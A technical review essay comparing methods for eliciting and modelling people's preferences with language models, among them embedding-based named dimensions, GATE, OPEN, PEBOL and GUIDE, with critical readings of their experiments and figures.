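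A model can predict well and still be wrong about what someone wants. *The Inversion Problem* (2024) describes the same gap in recommender systems. Their designers hope to identify preferences, but the systems predict clicks, and people can click mindlessly. Weights to words addresses a different part of the problem. It assumes that Ana's choices reflect what she wants and narrows down the possible reasons for them.

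### How the method arrives at "privacy"

The method starts with a collection of options in one domain. In the moral experiment, these were 300 actions from a dataset of everyday dilemmas. The researchers sampled 100 pairs of options, some with similar embeddings and some with very different ones, so that the pairs would include both fine and coarse differences.

They then gave each pair to Qwen3-32B, a language model from Alibaba, and told it to imagine a large, diverse group of people choosing between the two options. The model had to give five reasons for choosing each option, about 1,000 in all. Each reason had to be a short, general preference that could apply to other pairs, such as "values discretion" rather than "the colleague would be embarrassed in front of his team."

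In the third stage, the language model merged reasons that expressed the same idea into about fifty themes and condensed the most common themes into named dimensions. The researchers kept the ten dimensions along which the actions varied most. One is privacy, which ranges from actions that "involve public exposure or social visibility" at the low end to actions that protect personal boundaries at the high end. The other nine are moral integrity, social harmony, informality, tradition adherence, efficiency, financial prudence, decisiveness, creativity and structure preference.

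Next, the researchers gave every action a privacy score. The language model compared each action with others about thirty times, each time choosing the more private of the two. It judged every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and the researchers discarded any pair where the answer changed. They used the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the remaining answers into scores. A high score means that an action is private, whether or not anyone likes it.

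Finally, a regression finds the combination of the 4,096 numbers that best reproduces the privacy scores. This combination is a direction in the embedding, and actions further along it are more private. The researchers compared this direction with a simpler estimate, the average embedding of the most private actions minus that of the least private. The cosine between the two was 0.80, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The fitted direction also gives a privacy score to actions that the language model has never judged.

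No person supplied a reason at any of these stages. The list is also complete before Ana answers anything, whereas some systems in the next section can discover dimensions during a conversation with her. If she cares about something missing from the list, the statistical model will attribute her choices to whichever listed dimensions correlate with it. The researchers acknowledge that the list may inherit the language model's biases, and they did not check it against any independent classification of moral considerations.

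### Combining choices with corrections

The model of Ana has one weight for each of the ten dimensions, and the Bradley–Terry formula becomes

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₁₀d₁₀))]

If the first dimension is privacy, d₁ is how much more private A is than B, and w₁ is how much Ana cares about that. A negative weight means that she prefers the more public option. Leaving out constant factors, the estimator picks the weights that make this total as small as possible:

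−Σ log P(the option she chose) + λ Σ wₖ² + μ Σ (wₖ − fₖ)²

The first term is the loss used to train reward models, summed over Ana's choices. The second is the penalty on large weights, and λ sets its strength. The third brings in her corrections by pulling each weight towards a value fₖ that comes from her feedback on that dimension, and μ sets how strongly. With μ at zero, the estimator uses only her choices.

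The feedback comes from a panel that appears after each choice. It lists the three dimensions on which the two options differed most, relative to how much options usually differ on them, and proposes an interpretation of the choice for each. If Ana picked a much more private action, the panel might propose "You prioritize privacy". If the difference was smaller, it might propose that she values privacy. There are three lower levels, down to "downplay", and each level corresponds to a number, with zero in the middle. In one version of the experiment, people could only affirm or remove each proposal, and in another they could change the level.

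The researchers calculated f for privacy by averaging the numbers from every choice after which privacy appeared on the panel. Suppose it appeared four times, always with a proposed value of 1, and Ana affirmed it three times and removed it once. The average would be 0.75. The researchers then rescaled the ten averages so that together they were about as large as the weights fitted from choices alone. μ therefore measures how much to trust what people say about their reasons relative to what they choose.

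Some details of this scheme are debatable. Removing a proposal counts as a zero, which pulls the weight towards indifference, although Ana may only have meant that privacy wasn't the reason this time. Dimensions that never appear on her panel also count as zero. And because the proposals come from her choices, affirming all of them gives the model very little new information.

### The two experiments

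Both experiments ran online, and the researchers registered their hypotheses in advance. After five practice questions about the dimensions, each person made 20 choices between two options. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. The first group only made choices, the second could also affirm or remove the proposed interpretations, and the third could set each one on the five-level scale.

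To measure accuracy, the researchers fitted the model to all but one of a person's choices, predicted the one left out, and repeated this for every choice. In the choices-only group, they compared the ten named dimensions with ten random directions in the embedding. In the other two groups, they compared the named dimensions with and without the person's edits. The gains in the table are in percentage points.

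| Experiment and group | People | Compared with | Gain, tuned settings | Gain, live settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, choices only | 153 | Random directions | +8.1 | +7.3 |
| Dilemmas, affirm or remove | 146 | Named dimensions, no edits | +4.5 | +1.8 |
| Dilemmas, five levels | 151 | Named dimensions, no edits | +2.3 | +1.1 |
| Films, choices only | 152 | Random directions | +6.8 | +4.6 |
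| Films, affirm or remove | 151 | Named dimensions, no edits | −0.7 | +0.1 |
| Films, five levels | 146 | Named dimensions, no edits | +2.6 | +0.5 |

The live settings are the values of λ and μ used in participants' browsers during the experiment. They gave the edits more influence than was good for accuracy. For the tuned settings, the researchers repeatedly chose the values on four fifths of the participants and measured accuracy on the remaining fifth. This is a fair test because nobody's own choices helped to pick the settings used to score them. Anyone who applies the method to a new domain will first need a pilot study to find good settings, for which the researchers suggest about 50 people.

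In the experiment on moral dilemmas, both kinds of edit improved accuracy. Affirming or removing proposals helped more than setting levels, even though a level contains more information. The gap was 2.2 points, which could easily be chance with about 150 people in each group. People also compared two profiles of themselves, one from the model with their edits and one from the model without, each showing the dimensions they valued most and least. On a six-point scale of which profile was better and by how much, they favoured the edited profile by an average of 0.47 points in the affirm-or-remove group and 0.64 points in the five-level group.

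Participants in this experiment answered the question "Which action is more ethical or understandable?", so they gave moral judgments rather than saying what they would rather have. The two adjectives can also favor different answers, since lying to avoid an embarrassing scene is understandable but perhaps not ethical. The results for dilemmas therefore show that the method can model people's judgments, and only the film experiment tests it on preferences in the ordinary sense.

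For films the question was "Which movie would you rather watch right now?", and the ten dimensions included humour, suspense, emotional depth and family-friendliness. Setting levels improved accuracy by 2.6 points, but affirming or removing proposals did not improve it. Yet people liked the edited profiles much more than they had in the other experiment, by 1.07 points in the affirm-or-remove group and 1.37 in the five-level group. They judged these profiles at the live settings, where neither kind of edit measurably changed accuracy.

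People may simply have recognised in the profile what they had told the system a few minutes earlier. A profile can also describe someone better without predicting their choices better, if those choices rarely depend on the part that improved. Either way, someone's approval of a profile is poor evidence that it will predict what they choose. In a more demanding test, people rated one prediction from each model, on pairs where the models usually disagreed. In both experiments, they rated the edited model's prediction as more accurate, by 0.4 to 0.8 points on a six-point scale.

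The largest gains in the table come from the named dimensions themselves, but random directions are a weak baseline. Ten random directions out of 4,096 capture on average only about 0.24% of the variation between options. The researchers also tested a stronger baseline, principal component analysis, which finds the ten directions along which the options vary most but does not name them. The named dimensions predicted somewhat better than these on dilemmas and about equally well on films. For films, much of the gain over random directions may therefore come from having a good short summary of the options, whether or not its dimensions have names. Naming the dimensions does not seem to reduce accuracy, and people need the names to make edits.

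Edits helped most when the model had only a few choices to go on, and their advantage shrank as choices accumulated, as one would expect if a stated reason supplies information that choices would eventually supply anyway. Twenty choices still leave a lot to learn about a person, even when the model has the right ten dimensions. The researchers simulated people who cared about just two or three of the ten dimensions and, apart from some random mistakes, chose exactly as the model assumes. From 20 choices, the model without edits predicted 59% of these people's other choices for dilemmas and 65% for films.

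### What the 15% figure measures

The researchers also calculated how much of the variation between options the named dimensions capture. They took the differences between the embeddings of randomly paired options and computed the share of the total variance that lies along those dimensions.

| Domain | Options | Named dimensions | Variance captured | Share of the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
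| Moral dilemmas | 300 | 10 | 15.1% | 57.8% |
| Films | 100 | 10 | 14.6% | 46.8% |
| Wines | 100 | 15 | 17.2% | 53.0% |
| Chatbot answers | 50 | 15 | 6.2% | 14.4% |

Privacy captures 2.2% of the variance among the moral actions, more than any other dimension in that domain. The last column compares the named dimensions with the same number of principal components, which capture the most variance possible for a set of that size. Even the top ten components capture only a little over a quarter of the variance for dilemmas.

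The ten dimensions in the table explain 15% of the variance in the embeddings, not in people's preferences, since the calculation uses no choices. An embedding records everything that distinguishes two texts, including their subject and wording. If one action concerns a wedding and another a tax return, they will be far apart in the embedding even if Ana's judgment of them depends only on whether someone tells a lie. The share of variance a dimension captures therefore doesn't show how much it affects her choices, and a dimension that captures only 1% could decide all of them.

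*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between measurable preferences, which are the ways the options in a dataset differ, and expressed preferences, which are the differences that predict what people choose. A dataset can only reveal a preference about something that varies. In Community Alignment, the preference dataset from five countries, about 13% of pairs differ in how much the answers emphasise sustainability, and about 12% differ in whether an answer says that it all depends on the user's circumstances. Emphasising sustainability lowers an answer's chance of being chosen by 34 percentage points, while saying that it all depends changes that chance by 1 point.

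The low figure for chatbot answers also concerns measurable preferences, and it has at least two possible explanations. One is that the language model's fifteen dimensions for answers overlap a good deal. For example, practical answers also tend to count as actionable and efficient, so the dimensions cover fewer than fifteen separate qualities. Another is that the collection contained only 50 answers. The researchers never tested these dimensions on people's choices, so it is unknown whether they would predict those choices any worse than the dimensions for films do.

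### The claim that 21 preferences are enough

Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) give a very different figure in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*. They report that 21 preferences capture over 89% of the variation in preferences across individuals. If that were right, little would be left to discover about what people want from a chatbot except each person's weights on those 21 preferences.

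Their data came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. They kept 18,319 votes that picked a winner in an English conversation with a single question. For each vote, they told OpenAI's language model GPT-4o which answer had won and asked it for the most likely stylistic reasons. GPT-4o produced 4,469 different labels and grouped them into 230 categories, and the researchers kept the 21 that appeared in at least 1% of the votes. The most common were clarity (48% of votes), thoroughness (39%), accuracy (29%) and conciseness (15%).

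Vodrahalli and colleagues describe the 89% in three incompatible ways: as a share of the variation across individuals in the summary, of the 4,469 labels in the description of the method, and of the dataset in a caption. The first cannot be right, because the method never compares individuals. The second conflicts with their list of categories, which total 2,752 labels, or 62%. The third is the most plausible, and would mean that for 89% of votes, at least one of GPT-4o's explanations fell into a common category.

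That is a much weaker result, and broad categories make it easier to achieve. "Clarity" includes 474 labels, among them "situational awareness" and "visual or spatial imagery". A list with only three entries, say "content", "style" and "other", would cover 100% of the votes without explaining any of them. The 21 categories also include both thoroughness and conciseness. Most people want some of each, so the hard part is finding out how much length Ana will accept for a more complete answer, and a count of labels can't show that.

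Vodrahalli and colleagues checked GPT-4o's explanations with people. They showed 50 raters pairs of answers, told them which answer others had preferred, and asked them to tick all the likely reasons on a list. The raters ticked GPT-4o's reason over 70% of the time, which is good evidence that the explanations are plausible. They ticked "other reason(s)" 8.35% of the time, and the researchers conclude from this that the 21 categories cover over 90% of real human preferences. The 8.35% figure doesn't support that conclusion, because the raters saw specific reasons, such as "short and to the point", instead of the 21 categories. They were also guessing at someone else's reasons, and people who find a plausible one on the list have little incentive to tick "other" as well.

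### How many dimensions preferences have

The 15% describes how texts differ and the 89% describes how often a language model's explanations repeat themselves, so the two figures are compatible. Neither is direct evidence of how many considerations affect people's choices. A better test is to predict choices from a short list of features and measure how much less accurate the predictions are than those of a model without that restriction.

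Movva and colleagues did this for seven datasets of comparisons between chatbot answers, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds the difference between two answers' embeddings from a small number of features. It had 32 features, about four of which were active for a typical pair. A language model then described each feature in words. The features predicted the choices with an average score of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. On average across the datasets, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing and 84% of the full embeddings' improvement. Allowing more features barely improved accuracy and made the features more repetitive.

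A few dozen features account for two-thirds of the reward model's advantage in predicting pooled choices between chatbot answers. The remaining third shows that the choices also depend on things these features don't capture. Pooling can also make preferences look simpler than they are, because the effects of a consideration that attracts some people and repels others will largely cancel out.

For single individuals, the number of dimensions in these models depends partly on how much data there is. Twenty choices are too few to estimate a hundred weights, so weights to words would need a short list of features however complicated people were. The variation between options does not suggest a natural number either, because in all four domains it falls off gradually from one principal component to the next. Which features are used may matter more than how many. Movva and colleagues report that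 personal weights on their features improved predictions for Community Alignment after only a few examples from each annotator, whereas Eldagla and colleagues found no reliable benefit on the same dataset when they used embeddings from a reward model.

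## Asking people questions in conversation: GATE, OPEN and GUIDE

Weights to words fixes its list of dimensions in advance. A system that talks to Ana can ask what matters to her and choose each question based on her earlier answers. Three such systems differ mainly in how much they leave to the language model. In GATE, the language model writes the questions, interprets the answers and makes the predictions. In OPEN, it only lists the features and words the questions, and a statistical model does the rest. GUIDE also uses a statistical model but, like GATE, lets people answer in their own words.

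### GATE: a language model that asks and predicts

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who says she enjoys articles about tennis. She may follow the professional tour, or she may want to improve her serve. In GATE (generative active task elicitation), the system the paper introduces, a language model asks her which. The model receives a description of the task and the conversation so far, and writes the next question. After the conversation, it receives the whole transcript, which is the system's only record of her preferences, and a new item, such as an article. It then estimates the probability that she would say yes to the item.

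The researchers tried three styles of question. In the first, the model invents an example for the person to judge, such as an article about fusion cuisine. In the second, it asks yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person enjoys reading about health and wellness. In the third, it asks open-ended questions, such as what hobbies the person has and why they enjoy them. People could reply at any length in all three. The researchers had also tried unrestricted conversation, but the model tended to repeat itself, or to follow the latest reply and lose track of the task.

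The GATE experiments involved 388 people, with roughly 20 to 30 for each combination of task and method. Each person spent up to five minutes on one method and then judged a fixed set of new items. In the first task, people said whether they would want to read each of 16 newspaper and magazine articles. In the second, they said whether stealing a loaf of bread was morally acceptable in each of 28 situations. In the third, they said which of 54 strings of text looked like well-formed email addresses. Only the article task concerns what people would rather have. The bread task collects moral judgments, and the email task collects beliefs about a technical rule.

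In every task, one group answered no questions and wrote a paragraph describing their preferences or intuitions. The article task had two more baseline groups. One labelled random articles from a collection of 160,000, and the other labelled articles from 15 clusters in turn, so that the examples would be varied.

Li and colleagues measured how much the probability the model assigned to the person's actual answers had risen since before the conversation. They measured this after each minute and added up the gains, so a method scored better if it learned quickly. Open-ended questions did significantly better than the baselines on articles and emails. On stolen bread, they did about as well as the written paragraph. The preprint *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) compared GATE with written paragraphs in ten settings. GATE was ahead in seven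 on the measure that rewards speed, but in only six on accuracy at the end of the five minutes. Some of its advantage therefore comes from learning sooner, and the published paper reports that the gains level off after a while.

The email result is also partly due to a weak baseline, since people's written paragraphs made the predictions slightly worse than no information at all. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk" and later accepted one ending in ".edu". Of GATE's three styles, only the invented examples did significantly better than no interaction in this task. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people have trouble writing down such rules than that asking questions solves the problem.

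People generally found answering questions less mentally demanding than writing a paragraph, especially when they only had to judge examples or say yes or no. They also said the questions raised considerations they had not thought of. This helps if they already cared about the consideration, but a question can also create the preference it asks about. Li and colleagues checked for this by comparing how often people said yes to each test item after talking to the model and after writing a paragraph. They found no shift, though comparing group averages would miss changes that cancel out between people.

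All of these conversations used the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which is now several generations old. Mixtral, an open model from the same period, performed about as well in the article task, but it could get stuck on one topic. After one user mentioned post-apocalyptic fiction, Mixtral asked about little else for more than ten turns. When he asked to talk about running instead, it asked whether he had read about how running builds resilience.

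A newer model was not always better at interpreting the transcripts. One person had said that an email address need not contain a period after the @ sign. GPT-4o misinterpreted this and predicted that he would reject "user@domain.edu", which he accepted. The older GPT-4 predicted his answer correctly. With only the transcript, a developer would struggle to notice such a misinterpretation before it caused a wrong prediction.

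### OPEN: choosing the question that should reveal most

*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) presents OPEN, which all four GATE researchers also worked on. OPEN again uses GPT-4, which first lists ten features of the domain, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by likely importance. Ana's utility for an article is a weighted sum of its features. OPEN represents uncertainty about her weights with many candidate profiles, each giving one possible weight for every feature. The weights start out scattered around zero, more widely for the features that GPT-4 ranked as important.

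Each question compares two options, and each option has two of the ten features. This gives 45 possible options and 990 possible pairs. The statistical model picks a pair, and the language model turns it into a sentence and invents an example article for each option. When Ana chooses, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability of her choice under each profile. Profiles under which her choice was more likely gain weight.

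To pick the pair, OPEN calculates the expected information gain of each possible question. If θ stands for Ana's profile, q for a question and y for her answer, then

EIG(q) = H(θ) − Σ P(y | q) × H(θ | y, q)

where the sum runs over the possible answers. H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. It is −Σ p log₂ p over the probabilities of the profiles. The formula takes the uncertainty before the question and subtracts the uncertainty that should remain afterwards, averaged over the answers Ana might give.

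Suppose four profiles are equally likely, which makes 2 bits of uncertainty. If two favour option A and two favour option B, either answer leaves two profiles, or 1 bit of uncertainty, so the question yields 1 bit of information. If three favour A and one favours B, there is a 75% chance that three profiles remain, with 1.58 bits of uncertainty, and a 25% chance that one remains, with no uncertainty. The expected remaining uncertainty is 1.19 bits, so the question yields 0.81 bits of information.

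Mistakes reduce these gains. If Ana gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, the even split leaves two profiles at 45% each and two at 5% each, with 1.47 bits of uncertainty remaining, so the question yields 0.53 bits. The uneven split yields 0.41 bits.

Some questions also produce noisier answers than others. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with 20 Questions, where a player has to identify a famous man. Whether he is European is hard to predict but easy to answer once you know who he is. Whether he prefers thrash metal to death metal is almost as hard to predict, but knowing who he is hardly helps. In this example, the first question yields 0.80 bits of information and the second 0.01. A method that looks only for unpredictable answers would rate the two about equally. When Choudhury and colleagues tried such a method on film preferences, it did no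 better than leaving the choice of questions to a language model.

Handa and colleagues tested OPEN on news articles with 255 people, in six groups of 39 to 48. Each person answered questions for five minutes and then chose one article from each of 15 pairs from the *New York Times*. The score was the improvement in accuracy, again added up over time. It was highest when OPEN both chose the questions and made the predictions. It was lower when GPT-4 made the predictions from the answers to OPEN's questions, and when GPT-4 chose the comparisons and OPEN's statistical model made the predictions. GPT-4 therefore seems to have chosen less useful comparisons than OPEN and to have learned less from the answers.

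But when GPT-4 made the predictions, open-ended questions did far better than comparisons, including the comparisons that OPEN had selected. OPEN's statistical model could not use the answers to open-ended questions, so the study never combined these richer answers with the model's better record-keeping. The paper shows the scores only in a chart, with error bars of one standard error. With about 40 people per group and a single domain, the smaller differences between methods are uncertain.

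The language model still mattered a great deal for turning features into readable text. When one group saw OPEN's comparisons as raw lists of features, without the sentences and example articles, accuracy fell sharply, and one participant reported being "thoroughly confused". The participants also ranked the ten features by importance themselves, but predictions based on their rankings were poor. Replacing OPEN's own weights with a ranking, which keeps only their order, also reduced accuracy.

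People who talked to GPT-4 without the statistical model complained that it repeated questions or ignored what they had told it, as if it had its own "agenda". *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026) examines a similar problem, using a simulation without actual dialogue to study how a model's own preferences for certain kinds of information shape a series of questions. These preferences vary between models.

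### PEBOL: a belief about every item

*Bayesian Optimization with LLM-Based Acquisition Functions for Natural Language Preference Elicitation* (Austin, Korikov and colleagues, 2024) describes PEBOL, which keeps a belief about each item instead of about features. Every item has two numbers, one for evidence that the user would like it and one for evidence against. Both start at 1, and the expected utility is the first number divided by their sum, so it starts at 0.5. Suppose the system asks whether Ana wants to watch a children's film, and she says yes. A small language model trained to judge whether one text implies another then compares her answer with each film's description. If it gives *The Lion King* a 90% chance of fitting, the system adds 0.9 to the evidence for that film and 0.1 to the evidence against, which raises its expected utility to 0.63. If *Titanic* gets 10%, its expected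 utility falls to 0.37.

This method gets numerical evidence from the words in the item descriptions, while Ana only answers yes or no.

PEBOL is designed to find her favourite item rather than learn her whole utility function. In its best-known variant, Thompson sampling, the system draws a random utility for each item from its current belief and picks the item with the highest draw. A language model then writes a question about some aspect of that item. Items whose estimated utility is high or very uncertain are the most likely to be picked, so the system rarely asks about films she will almost certainly dislike.

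Austin and colleagues simulated 100 users, each of whom liked exactly one of 100 items, and let every system ask ten questions. A system scores 1 if it ranks the item the user likes first in its recommendations, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on, and 0 if the item is not in the top ten.

| Items | PEBOL | GPT-3.5 alone | Gemini Pro alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
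| Films | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Recipes | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

The comparison with GPT-3.5 is fairer because PEBOL also used GPT-3.5 to write its questions, and PEBOL clearly does better. Its advantage over Gemini Pro, the newer model, nearly disappears for recipes. A good part of PEBOL's success also comes from keeping a list of the aspects it has already asked about, which is much simpler than Bayesian updating. Without that list in the prompt, Thompson sampling's score dropped from 0.27 to 0.16 for restaurants and from 0.18 to 0.14 for films, slightly below Gemini Pro on its own in both cases.

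### How GUIDE turns sentences and choices into one posterior

*GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, September 2026) describes a system for investors that accepts both choices and free text. Suppose Ana has to pick one of 75 model portfolios for her savings. GUIDE represents what it has learned about her as 200 candidate utility functions, each with a probability. Each candidate is a set of weights, one per preference dimension, and a portfolio's utility is the weighted sum of its scores on those dimensions. Each score combines measured features of the portfolio. For example, the score for the dimension called risk tolerance falls with a portfolio's volatility and rises with its share of bonds, so despite the name, a high weight on this dimension favours safe portfolios.

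Each answer changes the probabilities of the 200 candidates but not their weights. After many answers, a few candidates can hold nearly all the probability. When that happens, GUIDE resamples the set, randomly varies the weights, and checks the new candidates against a log of everything Ana has said so far.

At each turn, GUIDE can ask Ana to choose between two portfolios, to say which of two dimensions matters more to her, or to confirm a rule. It calculates how much the answer to each possible question should reduce uncertainty about the ranking of the portfolios, adjusts the result for factors such as how well that type of question has worked recently, and selects the question with the highest score. The language model, Claude Opus 4.7, puts only that question into words.

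OPEN measures how much information a question is expected to give about the weights, so it can ask about a weight that makes no difference to any recommendation. GUIDE avoids this by measuring information about the ranking. *VISTA* (2026), a method for adapting a language model to a user's values from a few survey answers, measures information about the particular answers it will later have to predict. It stops asking when the best remaining question is expected to give less than a set fraction of the information expected from the best question at the start.

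The Bradley–Terry formula doesn't apply to free text, so GUIDE instead has the language model give every dimension a positive or negative score for how strongly Ana's sentence supports it. A fixed rule converts the scores into an adjustment for each candidate, raising those whose weights agree with the sentence and lowering the others. Stronger scores overall produce a larger adjustment, up to a limit.

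Suppose two candidates are equally likely, one that puts most of its weight on low fees and one that puts most on growth, and Ana writes, "I hate paying for management." If the rule makes the first candidate 2.7 times as likely as the second, its probability rises from 50% to 73%. Ana then chooses a cheap portfolio over a fast-growing one. This choice has a probability of 80% under the first candidate and 40% under the second, so it doubles the ratio to 5.4 and raises the first candidate's probability to 84%. The sentence and the choice each multiply the ratio, so their order makes no difference.

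This is an elegant way to combine the two kinds of evidence, but putting them on the same scale doesn't ensure that they are weighted correctly. The designers chose the formula that would produce the 2.7 in the example, which they call a quasi-likelihood. They did not estimate it from how often people with different preferences say such things. If the formula overstates the evidence in a sentence, one offhand remark from Ana, or the same remark made twice, could outweigh several of her careful choices.

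### Absolute constraints and new dimensions

In a weighted sum, a large enough advantage can outweigh any disadvantage. If Ana says she will accept nothing above a certain level of risk, no set of weights can express this exactly, because a high enough return would always compensate. GUIDE therefore stores such statements as rules. A hard rule excludes every portfolio that breaks it from the recommendations. A soft rule lowers the probability of candidates that conflict with it, and the reduction is greater when the conflict is larger or GUIDE's confidence in the rule is higher. With a confidence of 0.8 and a conflict of 0.5, a candidate loses slightly more than half its weight. Rules can also be conditional, such as accepting high fees only with higher returns.

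People often state a rule more firmly than they mean it. When a portfolio that otherwise suits Ana breaks one of her rules, GUIDE can ask whether the rule is absolute and where the limit lies. It can also change a hard rule to a soft one if she keeps choosing portfolios that break it.

GUIDE spends at least its first two turns finding out which dimensions matter, and it keeps looking for new ones later. When Ana mentions something that no existing dimension covers, the language model proposes a combination of features to represent it. The system accepts it only if the features exist in the data, capture something new and do not work against each other. So GUIDE can discover that Ana cares about sustainability if the portfolios have a sustainability score, but it couldn't represent a wish to avoid her former employer's shares unless some feature recorded whether a portfolio held them.

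GUIDE also starts with expectations based on a survey of American investors. A program searches the survey for groups that differ from the average by at least 10 points on a 100-point scale, such as older people with shorter time horizons, and records the differences as rules. A developer can accept, edit or delete each rule before GUIDE uses it for any client.

### The portfolio experiments

Tiwari and colleagues compared the systems on five simulated investors: an aggressive young one, a balanced mid-career one, a conservative retiree, and two with less common concerns, sustainability and geographic breadth. Each had a hidden utility function, and another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, played each investor. Every system recommended one of the 75 portfolios after each of 15 turns, and the researchers ran each conversation 50 times. They measured regret, which is the utility of the best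 portfolio minus the utility of the recommended one, so lower is better. The table gives the average regret over the five investors. Its middle rows show simpler versions of GUIDE that ask only for choices between portfolios.

| System | Turn 1 | Turn 3 | Turn 5 | Turn 8 | Turn 10 | Turn 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPEN | 0.678 | 0.541 | 0.560 | 0.519 | 0.457 | 0.455 |
| PEBOL | 0.651 | 0.499 | 0.461 | 0.400 | 0.392 | 0.348 |
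| GUIDE, choices only | 0.442 | 0.269 | 0.233 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.077 |
| The same, with survey data | 0.444 | 0.281 | 0.237 | 0.126 | 0.085 | 0.081 |
| The same, with survey data and new dimensions | 0.279 | 0.082 | 0.042 | 0.025 | 0.026 | 0.027 |
| Full GUIDE | 0.278 | 0.071 | 0.038 | 0.056 | 0.071 | 0.081 |

After five turns, GUIDE's regret is more than 90% lower than that of OPEN or PEBOL. But the comparison favors GUIDE, which used Claude Opus 4.7, while OPEN and PEBOL used GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller model. OPEN also described every portfolio with ten yes-or-no features that GPT-5.4-mini had made up for investments in general, whereas GUIDE used the measured features that the investors' hidden utilities depended on. Even the simplest version of GUIDE had much lower regret than OPEN, although both relied on choices between two options. Most of that difference probably comes from the features,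 and some may come from the choice of language model.

In the simpler versions of GUIDE, adding the survey data alone did not lower regret at any turn in the table. Regret fell only when Tiwari and colleagues also added the search for new dimensions. They credit the low early regret to the two parts together. They did not test the search without the survey data, so the two may work better in combination, but the table gives little reason to think that the survey data contributes much.

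Adding the other question types lowered regret slightly at turns 3 and 5 but raised it later. From turn 5 to turn 15, the full system's regret rose from 0.038 to 0.081, while regret for the version limited to choices fell to 0.027. By the end, the full system was no better than the version with neither survey data nor new dimensions. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that late in a conversation, a type of question that GUIDE has not used recently can look informative but worsen estimates that were already good. They point out that in practice the system would stop asking questions once its ranking stopped changing.

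Stopping early avoids the decline but doesn't fix its cause, which may be more serious. More evidence should not usually make a Bayesian system's recommendations worse if the system assigns the right probabilities to the answers. The decline seems more likely to come from GUIDE misestimating how informative some question types other than choices are than from using only 200 candidates, since the version limited to choices also used 200 and did not decline. The experiment doesn't show whether free text is one of those question types.

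### What simulated users leave out

GUIDE had an advantage because it assumes that utility is a weighted sum, as the simulated investors' hidden utilities were. Bose and colleagues' simulated people gave their low-rank reward model the same kind of advantage. The 50 repetitions show how much the results vary between conversations, but with only five investors, they show little about how the results vary between people. The model that wrote the investors' replies and the model that interpreted them also came from the same company. If the two models use a phrase like "moderate risk" in the same way, the free-text replies will be easier to interpret than a human client's.

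Austin and colleagues replaced a quarter or half of their simulated users' answers with random ones, and PEBOL still generally did better than the methods it was compared with. Real people are harder to handle than random answers, because they can misunderstand a question in the same way each time, get annoyed by repetition, or ask to talk about something else, such as running.

Li and colleagues checked whether simulated users can stand in for people. They had GPT-4 play people with various backgrounds or moral theories, and compared how well each method of asking worked on these simulated users and on the human participants. The methods that worked better on simulated users generally also worked better on people in the article and email tasks, but not in the moral task. One simulated participant was told only to subscribe to a Kantian code of ethics, which is much simpler than most people's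 views on stealing bread. Choosing investments probably falls between these tasks, since it involves measurable features but also fears and family obligations that a short description leaves out. Austin and colleagues and Tiwari and colleagues both call for studies with people.

### Should the language model be only the interface?

Tiwari and colleagues argue that a language model should be the interface to a structured process, not the preference model itself. They say that a language model on its own has no explicit representation of its uncertainty, draws inconsistent conclusions and gets stuck on irrelevant details. The user study of OPEN supports this for GPT-4, which predicted people's choices less well than a simple weighted sum did. The evidence for newer models is less clear.

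Choudhury and colleagues ran the most careful test of whether explicit calculation improves the questions. In their system, a language model proposes hypotheses, such as possible answers in 20 Questions, and discards those that conflict with earlier replies. The model also proposes several questions, and the system calculates the expected information gain of each. The table shows how often GPT-4o found the answer within 20 questions under different arrangements.

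| How the system picks the next question | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o writes one | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| GPT-4o reasons in writing, then writes one | 62% | 63% | 49% |
| GPT-4o picks from the proposed questions | 70% | 50% | 42% |
| Explicit calculation | 93% | 86% | 64% |

The calculation made a large difference even when GPT-4o could choose from the same kind of list. But this benefit depended on the hypotheses being consistent with the conversation. When the researchers skipped the step that discards conflicting hypotheses, the success rates fell to 25%, 52% and 19%, which for animals and things is worse than letting GPT-4o ask freely. Reasoning in writing also helped a lot. Newer models do much more of it, so the benefit of explicit calculation may have shrunk.

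20 Questions suits this method well because most questions have definite answers. Choudhury and colleagues also tested it on film preferences, with 200 simulated users and five multiple-choice questions each, and report noticeably better recommendations. Each hypothesis is a paragraph about someone's taste in films, and the language model estimates how a person with that taste would answer. The language model therefore supplies much of the content of the preference model, while the calculation tracks which paragraphs remain plausible. The method seems to work, although it doesn't fit the division into interface and preference model.

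GUIDE doesn't entirely fit this division, because its language model proposes the dimensions and rates how strongly each sentence supports them. A mistake at either step would enter the posterior like any other evidence. Regret fell most when the researchers added the search for new dimensions.

The comparison most relevant to the claim is between GUIDE and Claude Opus 4.7 on its own, because GUIDE runs on the same model. Tiwari and colleagues had Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4-mini interview the simulated investors without any statistical model, using either open-ended questions or choices between portfolios. They show the results only as curves. GUIDE reached its lowest regret sooner for the aggressive young investor and the conservative retiree, and they describe it as competitive for the other three. So a recent model without an explicit posterior came much closer to GUIDE's performance than OPEN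 or PEBOL did, at least with simulated investors. The studies of GATE and OPEN did involve people, but both used GPT-4, so they can't show how a recent model would do with human clients.

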